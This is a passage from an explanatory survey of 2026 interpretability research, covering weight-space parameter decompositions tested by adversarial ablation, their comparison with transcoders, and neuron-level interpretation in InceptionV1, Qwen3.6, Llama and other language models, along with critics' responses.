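| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 88% |

Removing both pieces together does no harm, so a circuit that leaves them out would pass the usual test. Random ablations are a better test, but the wrong word becomes the most likely output only when $m_A$ exceeds $m_B$ by more than 0.8, which happens in one random draw out of 50. The average probability of the wrong word is about 3.5 per cent. An adversarial search follows the gradient, and because keeping more of A and less of B always makes the output worse, it soon reaches the last row. Training then has to mark both pieces as needed on this input, or divide the weights differently so that nothing cancels.

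Random draws would eventually expose the problem with only two pieces, but may never do so in a model with thousands. If a failure requires 20 particular pieces each to be within a tenth of the right extreme, only one draw in 10<sup>20</sup> will produce it. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial search, running the search afterwards could find ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random.

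### What the training minimises

Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms. $f(W)$ denotes the original model's predictions, and $f(W'(r))$ denotes those of the ablated model.

- **Adversarial error**, $\max_r D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(W)\,\|\,f(W'(r)))$, is the difference between the two predictions under the worst ablation that the search can find.
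- **Random error** is the same difference for a random $r$. It keeps training from stalling early on, and from neglecting ordinary cases in favour of extreme ones.
- **Importance** is the sum of $g^p$ over all the pieces, averaged over tokens. The power $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 costs 0.01 at the start and about 0.4 at the end, so small values become expensive.
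- **Frequency** is the sum of $g^p \log_2(1+n)$, also averaged over tokens, where $n$ is the total of $g^p$ for that piece over the whole batch of text.
- **Remainder** is the average squared entry of $\Delta$. The ablations can also remove $\Delta$, so the model should not depend on it.

The frequency term is meant to break up pieces that do two unrelated jobs. Suppose two jobs come up on 2,000 different tokens, 1,000 for each job. The importance term adds up to 2,000 whether one piece does both jobs or each job has its own piece. The frequency term adds up to about 21,900 for one shared piece and 19,900 for two separate ones, so it favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error and don't claim it is the best measure of simplicity.

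The search for bad ablations also needs limits. When many circuits overlap in superposition, the idle ones each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. An unrestricted search could remove every idle circuit whose noise is negative and keep every one whose noise is positive, so that the noise adds up. Gross and colleagues met the same difficulty in their proofs. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same ablation for every text in a batch, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs and can't rely on chance noise in a single one.

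### Ten thousand pieces

The model has four layers, six attention heads per layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. It was trained on text from the Pile, a large public collection of prose and code. Of its 67 million weights, about 39 million are in the table that converts between tokens and lists of numbers. The researchers left that table whole and split the other 28 million weights, which form 24 matrices.

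They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and training used 9,972. On average, the model needs 205 of these at each token, or about 2 per cent. Each piece in a neuron matrix consists of 3,840 numbers and each piece in an attention matrix of 1,536, so all 9,972 take between 15 and 38 million numbers to write down. The decomposition simplifies the model because each token needs so few pieces, but as a whole it is not clearly shorter than the weights it describes.

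The next table shows how well the pieces predict text without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it predicted text as well as the pieces do.

| Version of the model | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces randomly cut down | 2.84 | 27% |
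| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row matters most for a causal model because it keeps only the pieces that the explanation counts as necessary. With only those pieces, the model performs as well as one given an eighth of the training. That compares well with the 10 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, which replaced just one layer's activity, although percentages from such different models are hard to compare. Still, the necessary pieces leave out much of what the model learned.

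The adversarial results are weaker. Each figure below is the divergence from the original predictions after the given number of steps in a search for harmful ablations of supposedly unneeded pieces.

| Steps of search | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps, removing pieces classed as irrelevant leaves a model that does worse than uniform guessing. The third requirement holds only against a fairly weak search.

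### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four blocks of neurons with them at once. When each method was trained in its usual way, the weight pieces gave a lower loss than the transcoders for the same number of active parts, counted in any of three ways. This comparison favours the weight pieces, because they are trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match the output of each layer.

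They therefore trained transcoders on the final output too, and the general advantage disappeared. But those transcoders worked well only on the kind of activations they were trained on. A transcoder in a later layer can read either the original model's activations or the slightly altered ones that earlier transcoders produce. Transcoders trained on the originals raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on the originals, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when tested on the altered ones. Transcoders trained on the altered activations did worse on the originals, apparently because the later transcoders had learned to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The weight pieces raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement. A transcoder could beat them under the conditions it was trained for, but it was then a worse description of what each layer does.

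The weight pieces also didn't become narrower when there was room for more of them. Across an eightfold range of capacity, the number in use after training stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972). By contrast, the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, and 57 per cent of the features in a small dictionary had more than one counterpart in a large one.

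Transcoders gave more consistent results. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece with its closest counterpart, the average similarity was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is identical and untrained pieces score 0.01. Compared separately, the read and write directions scored about 0.5. Ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81, though that figure compares only single directions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful sets of mechanisms rather than a single correct one. The small XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues enumerated make this plausible. But the low similarity could also mean that the training hasn't converged on the right answer, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

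### Attention spread over several heads

Wang and colleagues described the indirect object circuit head by head. In the four-layer model, no query or key piece in the second layer belongs to one head alone. The way attention works makes it possible to analyse such pieces anyway. A head's score for attending from token $i$ to token $j$ is a product of a query and a key, and when both matrices are sums of pieces, the score is a sum over pairs:

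$$Z_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c^{\top}x_i)\,\big(U_c^{\top} R_{\tau}\, U_{c'}\big)\,(V_{c'}^{\top}x_j).$$

Here $c$ is a query piece, $c'$ is a key piece, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two tokens' residual streams. $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens. The weights determine the middle factor, so we can use it to predict how a pair of pieces will behave at each distance without running the model.

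The largest query piece in the second layer, number 316, and the largest key piece, number 329, are both active on nearly every token. Their product is high at short distances and low or negative further away, which makes heads attend to recent tokens. One head does this much more than the others, and someone analysing the model head by head would have labelled it the "previous token head". Removing piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

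Query piece 316 also pairs with key piece 119, which is needed on 16 per cent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they draw attention to such boundaries from further away, and how far depends on the head. A third, more specialised behaviour involves query piece 308, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with one key piece for "it" and another for "there" and "here" to pick out phrases like "it is" and "there are". The detector is crude, since a verb will often attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

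This is an advance on attribution graphs that freeze the attention pattern, because it partly explains which positions the heads attend to. Bushnaq and colleagues explained three behaviours, mainly in one layer, but didn't trace what later layers do with the information.

### Princesses and brackets

The researchers also traced two predictions through the whole model. Given "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces responsible, they kept the weights fixed and trained new importance values for this one prediction, with and without the adversarial search.

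| Pieces kept | "Her" with only these pieces | "Her" under adversarial ablation of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (found without the search) | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 (found with the search) | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through the last layer's attention. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and raise the score of pronouns that could follow it. The pieces also work for "The lady lost". But they are enough only when everything else is off, because the rest of the model contains routes to other words that the six pieces don't suppress. Nainani and colleagues found the same flaw in the indirect object circuit.

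The larger set is more faithful but far from exact. The training rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of matching 0.586, so the set overshoots that value when it runs alone. It falls short of that value under adversarial attack, even though the search took only four steps. Nobody has explained what most of the 150 pieces do.

For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 it kept for the princess sentence. The short version again had six. When the researchers ran the princess sentence on those six pieces, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to a masculine pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

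The second case is closing a bracket. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and the search kept 158 pieces. Information about the opening bracket reaches the "v" through attention in the second, third and fourth layers. The second layer attends mostly to recent tokens and boundaries, and its output helps trigger a more specific query for an opening bracket in the third layer. Removing the third layer's contribution cut the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer the right kind.

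Removing the second layer's contribution from the full model was just as damaging and reduced the probability to 0.015. But when the researchers switched off everything except the 158 pieces and then removed the second layer's contribution, the probability stayed at almost 1. Anyone who ran only that test would have concluded that the second layer was irrelevant.

### An edit by hand

If a piece is a mechanism, changing it should change the model in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They left its read direction alone and replaced its write direction with the one that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, while its predictions after other colons were largely unaffected.

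For comparison, the researchers trained the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method that adds a small adjustment to a model's weights. With 10 examples, LoRA caused less disturbance than the manual edit close to the emoticons and more in the rest of the text. With 947 examples, it caused less in both places. The researchers say they picked this task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons. The result shows that a piece can have the role its label describes, but gives little evidence of how often pieces do.

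### From single inputs to the whole network

The main reason for requiring adversarial ablation is that it should allow explanations of single inputs to be combined. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of what could go wrong without it. A decomposition could have one piece for each text in the training data, which produces the model's output on that text and counts as important only there. One last piece, never important, would make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would reproduce every output with only one important piece per input, but it would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works.

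The third requirement rules this out. If a piece is unimportant on an input, switching it on must not change the output, and the invented pieces would interfere with one another as soon as several were on. The same property makes explanations add up. Let $S_1$ be the pieces needed on input $x_1$ and $S_2$ those needed on $x_2$. Then the two sets together should work for both:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2).$$

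If the princess and prince sets were both fully robust, their combined 215 pieces would give "her" after the princess and "his" after the prince. One could then add the sets for more sentences about pronouns, then for other topics, and eventually cover the whole model. Anthropic's attribution graphs can't be combined this way.

How much robustness this takes is an open question. With too little, the explanations don't combine, but if too much is required, the search will exploit harmless noise and reject good decompositions. As a practical standard, Bushnaq and colleagues propose robustness to the ablations that people are likely to make on the inputs they care about. That may be enough for editing a model, but not for a safety argument that has to cover every input.

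Combining sets also doesn't make them readable. As more inputs are included, the union grows towards all 9,972 pieces, which together are the original network in a different notation. Getting a causal model from it requires knowing how the pieces work together.

### The missing rules

Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't have these rules. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a given prompt, but nobody can calculate an output from them without running the original model. The influence estimates use gradients, which can be badly wrong when an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token. A small change to a piece then has almost no effect, even if removing the piece would have a large one.

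For some matrices the rule is nearly simple. The input to a query, key or value piece is a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier pieces, apart from a rescaling of the residual stream. The hard step is inside the block of neurons. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron's response is nonlinear and can depend on a mixture of all the pieces in the matrix before it. In the worst case, the effect of each piece would depend on all the others.

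Unrelated circuits that interact through shared neurons would spoil each other's results, so training should keep such interactions small. The researchers measured how often two pieces of the decomposition push strongly on the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs barely overlapped. The exceptions were mainly pieces that belong to the same group and a few that interact with nearly everything. Pairs overlapped much more in the second layer, where the researchers suspect that the decomposition partly failed. The measure is rough and doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output.

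A causal model would also need a rule for when each piece matters. At present, the importance network determines this, but it is larger than the language model and nobody has interpreted it.

### Larger models

Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens. By a rough count, the importance network alone used about twice as much computation as training the original language model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) estimate that decomposing the largest commercial models would mean scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known answer to check the results against.

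They reduce the computation by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs. Everything else stays in the remainder, which they keep active for other text. For CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, this took about 7 per cent of the computation and gave 1,638 pieces. A model made of those pieces alone imitated the original fairly well on CSS but failed on every other kind of text they tried. In a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, they found the pieces that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Swapping the write directions of two pairs of pieces made the model exchange the two answers, with very little effect elsewhere.

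The method gives up completeness to save compute, and it may also miss some of the mechanisms it targets. If two mechanisms do the same job, the pressure to use few pieces favours keeping one and dropping the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model with a deliberate backup, and their method missed many of the redundant pieces. They found signs of the same problem in the CSS results, and point out that full decompositions have not solved it either. Such an account could omit mechanisms like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

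The least encouraging evidence on scale comes from a rival group, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026). In *Weights Read and Write Features*, they applied Bushnaq and colleagues' method to one matrix in each of three larger models. They then gave a language model four passages on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

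| Model | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 22% | 57% |

In the editing tests too, removing the pieces most relevant to a feature was no more precise than removing random ones. The older method needs careful tuning for each new model, and the competing researchers who tested it may not have found the best settings. But scores on the two larger models stayed close to chance even when they ignored weakly important pieces, a change that had helped on the four-layer model.

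Cao and colleagues get their better scores by tying each piece to a feature of the model's activations, like those a sparse autoencoder finds, and by training the pieces to reproduce their own matrix's output. They split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and located parts of the indirect object circuit among them. However, they dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and withstand arbitrary ablations, because these gave mixed or worse results. Their pieces are easier to interpret, but without those requirements there is no longer a reason to expect explanations of separate inputs to combine.

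## Reading a network neuron by neuron: InceptionV1 and Qwen3.6

Transcoders and parameter components both need a second round of training. In 2026 several groups went back to studying individual neurons, which requires no extra training. Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. If that impression was wrong, a causal model could use the network's own variables and have no reconstruction error.

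### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is a Google network from 2014 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A team led by Chris Olah studied it neuron by neuron, and in 2020 published *Zoom In*, the article that made circuits a research programme. Many neurons had obvious functions, such as detecting curves or wheels, but one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The last layer seemed to be full of such neurons. Cammarata, a member of the team, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they found almost no neurons in that layer that they could interpret.

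Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons each encode five features, a single weight governs 25 connections between features, as the Effective Altruism Forum's explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* points out.

*Zoom In* also included a circuit that seemed to show where the mixtures came from. A car feature in one layer was spread across a set of dog-detecting neurons in the next. *Zoom In* concluded that the network was storing the car feature in whatever neurons had room, so that later neurons could recover it. This became the standard picture of superposition. On this view, the features that share a neuron are unrelated and could have been paired differently in another training run, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from the pairings. Researchers would then have to separate the features before doing any other work, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders.

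Experiments on very small networks supported the idea. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network that Anthropic trained to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons. When many features were active at once, each neuron represented one feature and the network failed to learn the rest. As features became rarer, it packed four into three neurons, and then three into two. This showed that networks can use superposition, but not that InceptionV1 did.

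### What Cammarata thinks the team misread

Cammarata now says the car-to-dog circuit was an error. No later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing it there. The team published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

The cat-and-car neuron also has a new explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. This explanation is better than "cats and cars" if it correctly predicts that the neuron will respond to new pictures of other objects with that shape. But changing the label doesn't change the network's arithmetic. The next layer still receives a similar number from this neuron for a cat and for a car, so other neurons' outputs are needed to distinguish them.

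A retrained network provides stronger evidence. Cammarata blames the messy late layers on flaws in InceptionV1's design, and says weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with newer techniques that help deep layers learn, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, they should have persisted in the new network, which was no larger.

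Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, the smallest networks should instead have combined the most unrelated things.

This is good evidence against superposition as the cause of InceptionV1's untidiness, but weaker evidence about other networks. Tidy object detectors are obviously useful just before the output of a network that names the objects in photographs, whereas a language model's middle layers have no such list of answers to choose from. Also, calling a neuron "easy to interpret" is a judgement about what makes it respond, while a causal model has to predict the effect of changing its value.

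To explain the remaining mixtures, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron's responses branch out during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated triggers. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 design, followed its least readable neurons, and found that they too had spread to neighbouring features.

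The history helps explain the mixture and could help researchers guess what else a neuron responds to. It doesn't shorten the causal model, though, because the finished neuron still responds to both patterns and the model has to include both.

### From photographs to language

Earlier attempts to read neurons in language models had little success. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

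The newer figures are for a slightly different unit. In many recent language models a neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate $g$ and a second value $u$, each of which is a weighted sum of the residual stream:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the gate controls whether the neuron adds much to the stream.

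| Gate $g$ | Second value $u$ | Activation $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, the neuron can either add $w$ or subtract it, and the two cases may serve different functions. Researchers therefore describe each sign separately and call each one a pole.

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, but warns against treating the percentages as precise, because they depend on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam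 engines and other technology of the period.

The auditing tool also made mistakes. It looked only at the preceding text, so it often gave the *Titanic* neuron "unrelated jobs" when the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata says that closer inspection almost always turns up a connection of this sort. That may be true, but people are good at finding connections after the fact, so a description is more convincing if somebody else can use it to predict the neuron's behaviour.

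### Testing descriptions in Qwen3.6

The following month, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire ran tests of that kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Each layer of the model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

To find out how many activations the model needs, they first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. The weak neurons differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean that 92.2 per cent of the neurons are useless. Finding the strong activations also requires running the model. Another part of the paper covers restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which suggests that the pruned model had lost some reasoning ability that the small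 rise in average loss didn't reveal. The bottom row of the table above has two negative inputs and a small positive result, the kind of activation that a rule based on strength would discard.

To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron in each context and which later ones use its output. They compared contexts this way because two passages may have little in common for a reader and still involve the same computation. They then grouped the contexts that work alike into what they call modes. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their causal effect, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

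Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways.

- **Prediction.** A language model that had only the description judged whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy opponent, since a passage about Colorado rarely looks like a random one. Telling Colorado from Utah would be a better test.
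- **Simulation.** The language model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. These estimates recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be recovered after removing the neuron.
- **Writing.** The descriptions were good enough for composing text that made neurons respond more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is the most impressive of the three results, because the description had to work beyond the examples on which it could have been based.

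Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting estimated activations in its place undoes some of the harm. The 73 per cent is a share of the most harm the test could undo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and that the test could undo at most 0.008 of that. The description then undoes about 0.0058, which is 58 per cent of the whole increase. The 73 per cent is also not the share of neurons that have been explained, and it does not measure how well the model would perform if every neuron ran on estimates at once. In that case the errors of each layer would feed into the next, as they did in Anthropic's replacement model.

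### Circuits made of neurons

A good description of one neuron doesn't show that a behaviour depends on only a few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B does. They used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb that follows has to agree with "secretaries". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of these and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. In each test, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. They also set the neurons in the circuit to their average values, to check that little of the preference remained.

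About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, which is about as compact as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features partly because they measured the output of the whole block, where every number is a sum over all the neurons, instead of the neurons' own activations. Using the activations made the neuron circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect removed the rest of the difference.

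Arora and colleagues then studied the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had analysed with transcoders. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering them. So at least one of the best-known attribution graphs doesn't depend on a trained dictionary. These results have the same limits as earlier circuits. The agreement test uses four sentence patterns and compares two words. It also leaves the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism.

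In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, addressed three common objections to interpreting networks through their neurons. Their main idea was to look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it respond.

| Objection | Result |
|---|---|
| One neuron responds to several unrelated inputs | In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once |
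| The way a model represents a concept changes between layers | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | It usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons stood for related concepts |

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but both answers include "John" (the software is John the Ripper), and the neuron raises the score of that word. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

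This makes the neuron's effect easy to state, but its causes remain as varied as before, and a causal model has to cover both. Readable neurons also help with facts, but a fact that survives until many of them have changed needs a long explanation. Testing those neurons one at a time could miss their role, for the same reason that backup heads hid the role of the name movers in GPT-2 small.

The 1 per cent figure also depends on how Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a model's internal state into words using that state's average effect on later computation. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt this average, and described an improved version of the lens.

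Whatever the exact figure, the neurons are useful for tasks that don't need an explanation of the whole network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

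### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's figure of 92.2 per cent comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The study capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose steeply. The same thing happened in every family of dense models (those without experts).

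| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For a causal model to be readable, the number of neurons in it matters more than their share of the network. Nobody can read an account of 286,000 active neurons for one token, even if each has a perfect one-line description. A narrow behaviour may need far fewer, as the 200 neurons for verb agreement show, but a model of the whole network has to account for everything the prediction depends on.

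The study also corrects Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent for the share of active neurons kept. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, plus all of a shared expert that works on every token. Counting the shared expert, that is about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together gives a better selection, and 12 per cent are then enough.

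Part of the tidiness may come from the router. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, which can make them look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, and the result may not hold there because the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

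The 2.9 per cent rise in Qwen3.6's loss may not be negligible, because a small rise can undo a large part of a model's training, as Bushnaq argued about sparse autoencoders. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into pieces, randomly cutting down the unneeded pieces raised the loss by 4.8 per cent, back to its level after 27 per cent of training. That conversion does not carry over directly to Qwen3.6.

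The problem probably gets worse with size. Bushnaq imagines destroying 95 per cent of the circuits in GPT-2 and in GPT-4. This might change GPT-2's predictions a great deal but not GPT-4's, because GPT-4's remaining circuits could still get many of the most common words roughly right. If so, a larger model can lose more of its structure within the same permitted loss of 2.9 per cent, and the number of important neurons grows faster than the table shows.

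### Where superposition may remain

The evidence about neurons doesn't settle whether language models use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in a well-trained network close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do.

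That need is great in the four-layer model, whose 12,288 neurons all write to a stream only 768 numbers wide, or 16 neurons for every number. Linsefors also cites the decomposition of that model, which has fewer active pieces in the neuron blocks than there are neurons. If the neurons held many extra features in superposition, one might expect more pieces than neurons. This evidence is only suggestive, because the decomposition was imperfect and its training rewarded using few pieces.

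Anthropic's toy network with 400 features fits this division fairly well. Its 30 "neurons" were a linear bottleneck between input and output, so they resemble a transformer's residual stream more than its neurons. The old evidence for superposition and the new evidence for tidy neurons may therefore both be valid.

When superposition moves from the neurons into the stream, the hard part of building a causal model becomes interpreting the connections between neurons rather than the neurons themselves. Two neurons with clear, separate functions can still affect each other slightly through the same kind of accidental connection that made so many of the transcoder's virtual weights meaningless. Gemma 3's largest model has about 1.3 million neurons, which make more than 800 billion pairs to sort into real and accidental connections.

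### What the critics dispute

The essay drew a lot of attention, and some of the objections concern how much it claims. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on the modular addition network, said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

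Potts's first point is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published their tests, which came out three weeks after the report. The second is harder to answer, because a neuron with a clear label is a better starting point for finding circuits, but researchers still have to find them.

According to *Media Monitor*, ARC's Jacob Hilton estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and objects that the essay makes the field look further along than it is. His percentage probably measures something different from the audit's, in which 90 per cent of poles have one main job. Cammarata counts poles whose job somebody can name, while ARC applies a much stricter standard, by which it has not fully explained even a network with 432 weights. There is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a network someone understands, so Hilton's number is best read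 as an expert's judgement of scale.

The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but argues that a theory has to work on unfamiliar input, since interpretability is meant to anticipate unexpected behaviour. The post suggests trying the methods on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense text, tokens known to make models malfunction, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A description of the Colorado neuron that works on ordinary text about Colorado may not meet that standard.

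### If every neuron had a correct description

If Goodfire's project were completed and every neuron in a language model had an accurate description, the descriptions would predict activations from text, but a causal model has to predict them from the values of other variables. When an experimenter forces an early neuron to a new value, many later neurons change while the prompt stays the same, so a description such as "active on text about Colorado" can't predict those changes. The modes that Tigges and colleagues found are a start on the rules a causal model needs, because they record which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use it. Calculating a new value also requires the strength of those connections and a way to combine them.

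The weak activations would also be missing. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are most precise there. Each weak activation may be trivial, but there are a great many, and a rise of only 2.9 per cent in average loss doesn't rule out a large combined effect on rare inputs. A safety argument would need to limit that combined effect for every input, a calculation that Gross and colleagues could not make work in much smaller networks.

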